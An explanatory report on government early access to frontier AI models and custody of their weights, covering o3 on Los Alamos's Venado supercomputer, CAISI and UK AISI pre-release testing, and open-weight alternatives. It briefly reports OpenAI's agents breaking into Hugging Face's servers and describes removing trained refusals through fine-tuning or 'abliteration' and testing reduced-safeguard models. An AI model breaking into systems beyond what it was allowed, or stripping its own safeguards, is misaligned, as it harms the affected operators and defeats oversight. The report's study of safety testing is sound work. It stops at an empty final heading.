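# Giving government research bodies early access to frontier AI models and their weights

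## What is early access, and how does it differ from holding a model's weights?

Early access is the use of an artificial intelligence model before the public has it. Over the past three years, the companies that train the most capable models, called frontier models, have given this access to government bodies in the United States and Britain. Officials want to learn before release whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon. Usually the model stays on the developer's computers, and the government body sends it questions remotely.

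A much rarer arrangement is to put a copy of the model itself on a computer that the government or its contractor controls. The copy is a file of numbers called the model's weights, and holding that file is called weight custody.

Early access means using a model before its public release, while weight custody means keeping a copy of the model's weights on one's own computers, so a research body can have either without the other. The public had been able to use OpenAI's o3 model for about four months when Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, announced that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer. A testing body, by contrast, can use an unreleased model for a few weeks without ever receiving its weights.

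### What the holder of the weights can do

A language model converts text into numbers and uses a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. The software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights are the stored numbers used in that calculation. A frontier model has billions of them, and the developer sets them during training by repeatedly adjusting them slightly until the model's predictions come close to the training examples. Training is very expensive. Running the finished model costs far less and requires only the weights file, software to do the calculation and enough suitable processors.

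Most people use a model without ever holding its weights. They send queries to a data centre, where the developer or a partner cloud company runs the model and sends back an answer. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper in CBS News's *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. He said some companies control every interaction with the helper, while others let people take it home and do what they like with it.

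The difference matters most for safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Some safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain questions. Others depend on the developer running the model on its own servers, where filters check queries and answers and staff look for patterns of misuse. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and said it had banned and reported their accounts. According to CBS News, Anthropic could detect this use partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. It would have had no accounts to monitor if those users had been running their own copy of the weights.

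A model's trained refusals come with its weights, but anyone who holds the weights can remove them. One way is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. A laboratory might fine-tune a model on its own technical reports so that it handles the vocabulary of reactor physics better. Fine-tuning on examples of compliance can wear away the refusals. Another method, called abliteration, edits the weights directly to suppress refusals. A developer can also offer fine-tuning on its own servers, where it can inspect the customer's examples and keep the weights, but someone who already holds the weights can fine-tune the model without using that service.

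Cappos called the safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download, "effectively meaningless". A government laboratory that holds a copy under contract has the same technical control over the model, but the contract and the laboratory's security rules limit what its staff may do with it.

Government users have legitimate reasons to want weaker safeguards. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Anthropic's. The models' safeguards misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. Officials who study weapons or computer intrusions can expect similar refusals.

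### Four levels of access

Arrangements between developers and governments fall into four levels, based on where the model runs and which safeguards it has. The table shows what each party can technically do. A contract can narrow any of these powers, such as when a developer promises not to record a tester's queries.

| Level of access | Who can see the queries | Who can alter the model | Who can update it | Who can switch it off |
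|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary early access: queries to a pre-release model on the developer's servers | The government user and the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| 2. Reduced-safeguard access: the same, with safeguards weakened or removed | The government user and the developer | The developer, which prepares the special version | The developer | The developer |
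| 3. Government cloud: the model runs in a data centre reserved for government customers | The agency, and the cloud company so far as its contract allows; usually not the developer | The developer, by supplying a new version; the agency only through whatever fine-tuning tools it has bought | The cloud company, once the developer supplies a new version | The agency or the cloud company; the developer only if the contract provides for it |
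| 4. Weight custody: the weights are on a government machine | The laboratory and its operator | The laboratory and its operator | The laboratory, once the developer delivers a new file | The laboratory and its operator |

Under ordinary early access, the developer keeps control of the model and can withdraw it in the middle of a test or replace it with a newer version. The developer can also read the test questions. This is a problem for testers who want to reuse them, because the developer could train its next model to do well on them.

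Testers are given models with reduced safeguards because they learn very little from a refusal. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a power station's control system, the tester knows that the refusal works on that wording, but not whether the model could have given a useful answer. Developers "frequently provide" models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI, the main US civilian testing body, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). NIST did not specify whose computers run those models, but it said the agreements support testing in classified environments, so some of this work may happen where the developer can't see it.

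In a government cloud, a commercial company runs the machines but keeps them apart from its public service and follows the government's security rules. The developer can no longer see the queries, and the agency does not hold the weights. The public can also use many of the models at this level, so it often involves no early access. Anthropic stated in June 2024 that it was the first company to deploy frontier models on classified US government networks, as Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (2026). By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Harris and Cho do not specify whose machines run these models. A classified network can connect to a cloud company's data centre or a government one, so some of these deployments may be closer to weight custody.

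With weight custody, the developer can no longer control the laboratory's copy of the model remotely. If it finds a flaw, it can correct its own servers within hours, but the laboratory's copy stays as it was until someone delivers and installs a new file. On a classified network, the developer also cannot see how people use the model, apart from what its own cleared staff may see. OpenAI prepared for this when it announced its agreement with the national laboratories in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), promising "careful and selective review of use cases" for nuclear security work and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances.

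### Testing a model and using it for research

Government bodies want these models for two purposes. One is to test what the models can do and how their safeguards fail. The other is to use them for research on other subjects, such as materials or disease.

Suppose a developer gives a laboratory one month with an unreleased model. A biologist there asks it for help growing a dangerous virus, to test how much it would help an attacker. She needs the safeguards off. A wrong answer does no harm and is itself a finding. The developer should get her results before release so that it can act on them. A physicist at the same laboratory uses the model to study how plutonium ages, one of the tasks Los Alamos National Laboratory has named for Venado. A month is of little use to him because he will need the same version of the model next year to repeat his calculations. If he misses a wrong answer,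 it could end up in an assessment of a nuclear weapon. His queries also contain secrets, so he cannot let the developer's ordinary staff read them.

An agreement written for the biologist would therefore provide short-term access with weakened safeguards and require a report to the developer. The physicist's agreement would have to settle how long he keeps a fixed version of the model, who checks the answers and how strictly to limit what the developer sees. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of June 2026, provides for the tester's kind of access, up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners.

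"Research" can mean testing a model or using it as a research tool. CAISI's agreements cover "targeted research" as well as evaluations, but NIST describes the aim of that research as better assessment of AI capabilities and better AI security, which belongs with testing. One laboratory can also both test models and use them. Before its models went to Venado, OpenAI had worked with Los Alamos to assess whether advanced models could help someone create a biological weapon.

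### The government bodies

The US Department of Energy's national laboratories carry out research in fields from particle physics to energy, and some also design and maintain nuclear weapons. OpenAI puts the laboratories' scientific staff at about 15,000. The government owns most of the laboratories, but a private contractor, called the operator, employs the staff and manages the work. Triad National Security, LLC, operates Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. When such a laboratory holds a model's weights, the operator is therefore involved as well as the developer and the government. Los Alamos involves still more parties, because it shares its Venado supercomputer with researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, which have their own operators.

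CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, 2026). In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*), and the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST still lists the office's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, under the name CAISI.

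According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent director in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. As of May 2026, Congress had not passed any of the draft laws that would give the office permanent legal standing.

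The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its role in early access comes from Executive Order 14409, which assigns the NSA's director to decide which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those with advanced cyber capabilities. The order does not define the term, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The threshold comes from a classified test, so a developer cannot look it up but can ask the government whether a particular model meets it.

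The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Kommersant's Russian-language report on its access to American models, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful AI models. No major AI developer is based in Britain, so the institute depends on foreign companies for the models it tests. The companies supply them under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026). American testing is also voluntary, and Executive Order 14409 says its testing provisions should not be read as authorizing compulsory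 licensing or approval of new models.

### Timeline

- 2023: Britain sets up UK AISI after the first international summit on AI safety, and the United States founds the institute that later becomes CAISI.
- August 2024: The US institute announces research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, by the account of MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.
- January to August 2025: OpenAI signs an agreement with the US national laboratories, and Los Alamos later announces that o3 is running on Venado, by then on a classified network.
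- May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June to August 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, and the White House completes a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of AI models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.
- September to October 2026: The White House asks for a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tests them, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. On 12 October Britain's AI minister announces that the institute has access to the latest models.
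- November 2026: The Associated Press reports that the White House has become an informal supervisor of CAISI's officials.

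## How do national laboratories use frontier models in their own research?

Scientists at the US national laboratories use frontier models to write code, search the literature, plan experiments and analyse data. Much of this work runs on companies' cloud services, but in 2025 Los Alamos installed a copy of OpenAI's o3 on its Venado supercomputer, where scientists can use it for classified research on nuclear weapons. Developers signed more agreements with the Energy Department that December, but those mostly offer cloud access or a plan for later cooperation. Laboratories can also download open-weight models and run them without an agreement with the developer.

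### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

OpenAI and the laboratories announced their agreement on 30 January 2025. The laboratories were already using OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications, including the design of new materials and quantum algorithms, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Under the agreement, researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would also share a copy of a model on a machine that would move to a classified network. OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model", one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

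Venado opened in April 2024. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with 2,560 Nvidia chips, each combining an ordinary processor with one designed for AI, and in August 2025 it was the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer. It was therefore well suited to running a large language model, though Los Alamos had bought it for scientific computing more broadly.

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing o3's weights, according to Vox's April 2026 article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The public had been able to use o3 for about a month by then. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory mentioned the briefcases in its announcements, so this part of the account rests on Vox's reporting. On 28 August 2025 the laboratory announced that o3 was running on Venado and that the machine was on a classified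 network.

Accounts differ on when Venado moved to that network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (1 May 2025) describes the machine's new work "as it moves to a classified network". The August announcement dates the move to "earlier this year". Vox dates it to August and reports that scientists first used o3 for a wide range of other research.

These accounts are compatible if the move began in May and finished in August, shortly before the announcement. Vox may instead have mistaken the announcement date for the date of the move. If Vox is right, o3's weights were on a machine that was not yet on the classified network for up to three months. If the laboratory completed the move in May, the weights may have gone straight into a classified setting.

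The move cut off a number of unclassified projects on Venado. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in October that it is buying two new supercomputers, Mission for classified work and Vision for unclassified work. Vox expected both in the summer of 2026, but the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) has since said that only a first server was due that summer, for testing, and that the two systems will be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028. Researchers without access to classified systems will therefore have gone well over a year without Venado before its successor is ready.

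### What scientists use the model for

Scientists type questions to o3 from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Los Alamos has named the ageing of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats as subjects for Venado's classified work. Teresa Robbins, then the acting head of the NNSA, said the agency was using its computing power to support the use of AI to analyse diagnostic data, design experiments and run its facilities better. She was speaking about AI in general, so some of this work may not involve o3.

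The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests, and the laboratories now rely on simulations and old test records to judge whether the country's nuclear weapons still work. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested in an interview with Vox that AI could help weapons scientists find an explosive that does not go off when dropped, or one made without toxic chemicals. He said it might also make weapon components cheaper and safer to manufacture. He did not say that o3 had achieved any of this.

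Demand for o3 was overwhelming from the start, according to Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high-performance computing. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he told Vox. This is evidence that scientists like the tool, but it doesn't show how often the answers are right or whether the tool speeds up research. Neither the laboratory's August 2025 announcement nor Vox's article gives a measured result for o3. Secrecy may be part of the reason, since a laboratory could hardly publish a comparison of weapons calculations done with and without the model.

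Los Alamos has published measurements for other AI work on Venado, but these are not results from o3. In one project, scientists trained models to predict how the atoms in a material push and pull on each other. Venado ran tens of thousands of quantum-mechanical calculations a day to produce the training data, and the team could make a new model within 24 hours. Without Venado, the calculations for each model would have taken weeks. In another part of the same series, the laboratory reported that a second team had trained a model with 3 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, to predict how materials break. The model covered five materials, including steel, tungsten and a plastic-bonded explosive. Most earlier scientific models of this sort had fewer than a million parameters and needed retraining for each material.

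The laboratory built both models itself and trained them on simulation data. They show that an AI supercomputer is useful to scientists, but they are not evidence about the value of a commercial language model.

It is also unclear whether Los Alamos has trained o3 on classified data. Vox describes the records of past nuclear tests as training data for AI, but does not specify whether it means o3 or models the laboratory built. Asking o3 about a classified document would not change its weights, but fine-tuning it on such documents could put classified information into the weights, and OpenAI's ordinary staff could not then see them. Los Alamos has not announced that it has fine-tuned o3 on classified documents.

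### How an isolated network changes the model's use

Venado has no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI cannot monitor o3's use there remotely and must deliver any update by hand. The model also cannot search the web, so its answers can draw only on its training and the documents the laboratory gives it.

Giving a model relevant documents can help a good deal, depending on the model. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Los Alamos and Nvidia, tested this with 250 questions on inertial confinement fusion, in which a powerful laser or similar device compresses a capsule of fuel until it fuses. Each model first answered from memory, and two of them then answered with tools for finding relevant literature. Gemma 4, a small open-weight model, rose from 34.7 points out of 100 to about 49. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.4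 went from 63.2 to 64.5 at best, a difference small enough to be chance.

GPT-5.4 probably gained little because it had already learned most of the published science. No public model should have learned the contents of classified reports, so supplying those reports might help even a strong model on Venado, though the study did not test this.

An isolated model also falls behind newer releases. When Los Alamos announced the installation in August 2025, it described o3 as OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that a year later OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, a cloud service approved under the federal government's FedRAMP security programme. An official with an ordinary subscription could then use a much newer model than the one known to be on Venado.

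There appears to be no public announcement that OpenAI or Los Alamos has replaced o3, though they could have done so in secret. The evidence that it is still in use is weak. NNSA (2025) referred only to "o-series" models in its own version of the August announcement, and OpenAI named no model when it described the deployment that December. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026), an April 2026 presentation by a Livermore computing specialist, includes "o3" as a label in a diagram of software that the laboratory's users can connect to. The label might refer to the copy on Venado, to OpenAI's cloud service or to an example.

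Having an older model matters little to a scientist who needs a fixed version to repeat old calculations. But a scientist who wants help writing simulation code would rather have the newest model, and may be tempted to do as much of the work as possible on an unclassified computer.

### OpenAI's promise to review nuclear uses

When OpenAI announced the agreement, it called nuclear work "highly consequential" and promised selective review of nuclear uses. It said that its researchers with security clearances would give safety advice, but it did not specify whether they or others would carry out the review.

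The promise also does not specify how the review works. OpenAI might approve broad categories of research once or examine individual projects. It did not say whether it can refuse a use the laboratory wants, or whether its reviewers may read what scientists have typed. On an isolated machine, the reviewers can learn about a project only if the laboratory tells them.

The scope of this work is also uncertain. OpenAI described the laboratories' nuclear programme as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons around the world, while the officials who spoke to Vox described keeping American weapons working and improving them. A less sensitive explosive could fit OpenAI's description because it would make a weapon safer to handle, but making components cheaper to manufacture fits it less easily.

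The review was publicly promised, but little is publicly known about how it has worked in practice, and there is no public account of a project that reviewers approved, changed or turned down. The laboratory did not mention the review in its August 2025 announcement. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) covers the Venado deployment but does not describe the review, saying only that the work applies the company's models to "complex scientific and national research challenges".

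OpenAI later made much more specific commitments to the Pentagon in its 2026 agreement to supply models for classified networks. Under the agreement, OpenAI keeps the models in the cloud and runs its own classifiers, which are programs that check how people use a model. It can update those classifiers, and its security-cleared engineers work with the government's users. OpenAI argued that its limits on use were "more enforceable because deployment is limited to the cloud", as quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*.

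By that reasoning, OpenAI's limits are harder to enforce on Venado. OpenAI could have delivered classifiers with the weights, but it has not said that it did, and it could not update them remotely. The risks also differ, because the Pentagon agreement deals with surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the scientists on Venado ask questions and check the answers before anyone acts on them. Still, if OpenAI regards control of the cloud as its best protection in military work, at Los Alamos it has to rely more on its review of nuclear research.

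### The Genesis Mission agreements

The White House launched the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to speed up research with AI, in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the programme had grown into a $5 billion effort, and that the two laboratories were to lead 13 of its projects, on subjects including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

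The U.S. Department of Energy announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations on 18 December 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Such memoranda usually create no enforceable duties. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), some signatories already had projects with the laboratories, while others had only answered a public request for expressions of interest. A company's name on the list is therefore not evidence that any laboratory received a model from it.

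Google DeepMind made the most concrete offer that day. It promised scientists at all 17 of the department's laboratories "accelerated access" to its research tools, starting immediately with AI co-scientist (Kohli and Lue, 2025, *Google DeepMind & DOE Partner on Genesis*). This system uses several copies of Google's Gemini model working together. A scientist gives it a research goal, and it reads the literature and proposes hypotheses to test. It had earlier suggested existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, and laboratory experiments supported some of those suggestions.

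Three more tools were to follow in early 2026. AlphaEvolve writes and improves algorithms, AlphaGenome helps scientists interpret the parts of DNA that do not code for proteins, and WeatherNext forecasts the weather. Google runs AI co-scientist in its own cloud, and Kohli and Lue do not mention giving the laboratories any weights. They also do not say how long before other customers the laboratories would get access. "Accelerated access" suggests priority, but only some of it may be early access, meaning use of a model before the public can use it.

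The same laboratories can also use Gemini for Government, which provides Google's general models, including Gemini 3, through a government-approved cloud. This is an ordinary service for government customers.

OpenAI's memorandum was mainly a plan for future work and did not itself deliver another set of weights. It covers information exchange and gives the two sides a way to negotiate further agreements on particular projects, such as fusion energy. At the same time, OpenAI described its earlier work, including an event at which more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried its models on problems from their own fields and reported where the models failed.

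Anthropic also signed one, but the department did not specify what Anthropic would supply. The table compares these arrangements with the copy of o3 on Venado.

| Arrangement | What the laboratories get | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 on Venado (2025) | A copy of the weights on a classified supercomputer | Weight custody of a model the public could already use |
| Google DeepMind's accelerated access (from December 2025) | AI co-scientist through Google Cloud, with three other tools to follow | Priority access, possibly early; no weights announced |
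| Gemini for Government | General Gemini models in an approved cloud | Ordinary service |
| OpenAI's memorandum (December 2025) | A framework for later agreements | None by itself |
| Anthropic's memorandum (December 2025) | Not specified by the department | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise (August 2026) | A public model in an approved cloud | Ordinary service |

Of these, only the Venado deployment clearly gives a laboratory the weights of a closed model, partly because not all research requires them. A biologist studying published genomes can send her questions to Google's cloud and get improvements as soon as Google makes them. The case for holding the weights is strongest when the questions are secret.

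### Using open-weight models instead

A laboratory can also meet that need by downloading an open-weight model and moving it onto its classified network. Livermore already offers its scientists both commercial and open-weight models. According to Westlund, it gives each user $500 a year to spend on leading commercial models, which they may use only for unclassified work, including work with controlled information that is sensitive but not secret. It also hosts an open-weight model on its own machines, which is free to use and available for classified work as well.

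Open-weight models have practical advantages for a laboratory. It does not have to negotiate with the developer, and the developer cannot later withdraw the model or object to a use, provided the public licence allows it. Staff can install copies on several machines, fine-tune them and replace them whenever a better model comes out. They can also decide how much text a model handles at once. Radha and colleagues found that limits on closed services hindered their attempt at a complicated fusion problem with many steps, and they valued the greater control that open weights allow.

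Open-weight models have also become good enough to compete on some scientific questions. The fusion study compared 22 models, with three attempts at each question. These were the leading scores:

| Model | Weights | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 69.2 |
| Inkling Small | Open | 65.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 63.2 |
| Nemotron Ultra | Open | 58.3 |

The best open-weight model finished ahead of one of OpenAI's closed models and about three points behind Anthropic's. For classified work, the useful comparison is between today's open-weight models and the last closed model a developer delivered. The main results don't include a score for o3, so they don't show whether Los Alamos would do better to switch to an open-weight model, but they weaken the assumption that an older closed model is worth the trouble of a special agreement.

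The scores need some caution because two of the three language models that marked the answers, GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra, were also competing. Nvidia, which makes Nemotron, employed several of the authors. The judges did not know which model had written each answer, and all three put the same models in the top three places. The human experts agreed with every decision they checked, but they checked only 30. OpenAI had released a newer model than GPT-5.4 by the time the study appeared, so the gap between the best closed and open models may have been wider than in these figures.

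Laboratories can try to close that gap by training an open-weight model on their own subject. Radha and colleagues built Prospero this way from an Nvidia model with 49 billion parameters. They first trained it on about 1.3 million scientific documents, then on about a million questions with worked answers. Its score on the 250 questions rose by 10.7 points, from roughly 30 to 40. It improved on 169 questions and did worse on 53.

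Despite this substantial gain, Prospero still finished far behind Inkling Small, which the laboratory had not specially trained on fusion. A laboratory that spends months adapting an older model may find that a newer general one does better without any adaptation. Specialising can also damage a model. As one intermediate version was trained on more fusion papers, it left more questions unanswered on a general science test, and the team had to train it further to recover. The team recommends testing what a model already knows before paying for this kind of training.

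Their results come from published science, however, which was probably in the general models' training data. The researchers expect special training to matter more for proprietary subjects. Nuclear weapons data is an extreme example, since developers cannot include it in a public model. The laboratory would have to do that training itself, and open weights let it do so without asking the developer.

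Open weights do not prevent wrong answers. On the questions that required a numerical calculation, the judges found serious physics errors in 58 to 71 per cent of the answers, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 scored best on these questions, with only 58.9 points. A laboratory that uses any of these models for weapons calculations therefore needs a physicist to check the work. If the model is open-weight, the laboratory also has to find and fix the faults without the cleared researchers that OpenAI promised to Los Alamos.

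## How do government bodies test models before release?

Government testers try an unreleased model on hacking, biology and chemistry tasks, then report privately to the developer. The developer can fix what they found and let them test again before release. In the United States, CAISI does this under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a second route, led by the NSA, for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers take part in both voluntarily.

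### The steps of a test

Testing starts when the developer notifies the government body, since outsiders cannot know when an unreleased model will be ready. American developers would normally notify CAISI, which NIST describes as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing. Early notice gives the testers time to find subject experts who, for classified work, also hold security clearances.

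The developer then provides one or more versions of the model. An early version lets testers start sooner, but the developer may keep training it, so the released model may be more capable than the one they tested. A nearly finished version gives more reliable results but leaves less time to act on them. Testers may therefore want both, and they may also want a version with weakened safeguards.

Next, the testers give the model questions or scenarios and study its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A cyber test might use a practice network in which the model must find a weakness and use it to reach a protected file. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that officials have become more concerned about this ability since Anthropic's Claude Mythos and similar models proved able to find thousands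 of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software.

Checking only whether the model reached the file can mislead the testers. Many models now work as agents, which carry out a long series of steps without further instructions. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the example of booking a flight in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. A tester who confirms that the booking exists could miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way. An agent in a cyber test might likewise reach the right file after breaking into a computer outside the exercise, and the tester would find out only by reading the record of its actions.

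In biology and chemistry, testers want to measure uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what that person already knows. One recent tool is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISI. The questions cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and their answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on DualChem. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

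Those scores measure the accuracy of the answers, which is only part of uplift. A correct answer gives no uplift to a chemist who already knew it, and a novice may be unable to use it. To measure uplift directly, testers would have to compare what novices can do with and without the model, which takes much longer than marking 600 answers.

Scale kept the questions private so that models could not learn them in training.

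After testing, the testers share their findings privately with the developer. NIST describes the purpose as information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides how to respond. If the model is too helpful to attackers, the developer can train it to refuse more requests or add filters. If it lies or does things nobody assigned it to do, the developer might disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. Learning of such flaws early is one of the main benefits to the developer.

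The testers may then try the altered model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again, after which the developer decides whether to release the model. A second round can show whether the fix works against attempts the developer did not expect. CAISI's agreements also let it assess models after release, when the public may have bypassed the safeguards in ways the testers missed.

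### Testing with the safeguards off

Testers ask for a version with weakened safeguards because a refusal tells them so little, but they learn most if they run the same tests on the ordinary version as well. The combinations have quite different consequences for the developer:

| Safeguards off | Safeguards on | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives dangerous help | It refuses | The ability is there, and public safety depends on how well the safeguards hold |
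| The model gives dangerous help | It still gives that help | The safeguards fail and need repair before release |
| The model gives no useful help | It refuses | The safeguards probably matter little for this task at present |

Testing the version without safeguards also gives an idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights after removing the trained refusals. This helps the developer decide how strictly to guard the weights, even if the public version refuses every dangerous question.

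The DualChem results show why testers need the ordinary version too. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway, which a test of chemical knowledge alone would not have shown. Madhu Sehwag, the research lead at Scale, said her team had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but FedScoop reports that they found no such relationship.

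A model's success in a test is stronger evidence than its failure. A model that breaks into the practice network has shown it can do so, at least under those conditions, but one that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or stopped too soon. Removing the safeguards may also have changed the model in other ways, so its results may not match what a user could get by bypassing the public version's safeguards.

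Even when a model clearly succeeds in a test, it may not succeed in the real world. A practice network may have no staff watching for intruders, and someone with correct instructions for making a dangerous chemical still needs materials and skill. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that results vary for more reasons as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. Both were discussing evaluation in general, but their criticism also applies to government tests.

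A pre-release test can show that a particular version of a model has a dangerous ability or that its safeguards have a weakness, but it cannot show that the model is safe. The danger after release also depends on who can use the model and for what, and the developer can change both after testing ends.

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI's oldest agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). NIST said the parties had renegotiated the agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions to CAISI and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but did not specify which terms had changed.

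On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover tests before and after release as well as other research, but the announcement does not specify a minimum time for a test or how early a developer must give notice.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The announcement does not separate these from assessments of models already in public use, and the total may include CAISI's published evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The number of models tested is also unclear, since CAISI could evaluate one model several times. If the count began with the agreements of August 2024, CAISI completed about two evaluations a month, which is a lot for such a small office.

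Evaluators from other government agencies may join CAISI's tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. This helps with subjects such as nuclear weapons, where the people who can recognise a dangerous answer work in other agencies.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. An expert who knows how a weapon works can judge whether a model's answer is correct, but her question and her explanation of what the model got right may both reveal secrets. She can work more freely where the developer's staff without security clearance cannot see the exchange. The developer may then receive only a general warning, or a fuller report that only its cleared employees can read, which makes any fault she finds harder to fix.

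The public now learns less about these tests than it did. The Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In November the Associated Press reported that the office had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun asking in August about the missing reports. The change need not affect developers, who receive the private findings separately. But outsiders can no longer use CAISI's reports to check a developer's claims about a new model.

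CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was director for four days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Evaluations may have continued normally throughout, but developers preparing releases have had to deal with an office whose leadership and instructions kept changing.

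### How UK AISI's position differs

UK AISI has a larger budget than CAISI, so it can pay for more specialists and computing time, but the American government can influence when it gets models from American developers.

In the autumn of 2026, the White House asked that the United States review new models first. If it does and the release date stays fixed, British testers would start later and the developer would have less time to act on their findings. Testing in parallel would avoid this. A developer could also learn more from two teams with separate methods, since one may find a weakness the other missed.

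Britain's AI minister announced the institute's access in October. How much the institute can learn from it depends on how much time it gets and which version of the model it receives. Testers may learn more about a model's abilities from a few days with a version that answers everything than from several weeks with one that refuses their questions.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

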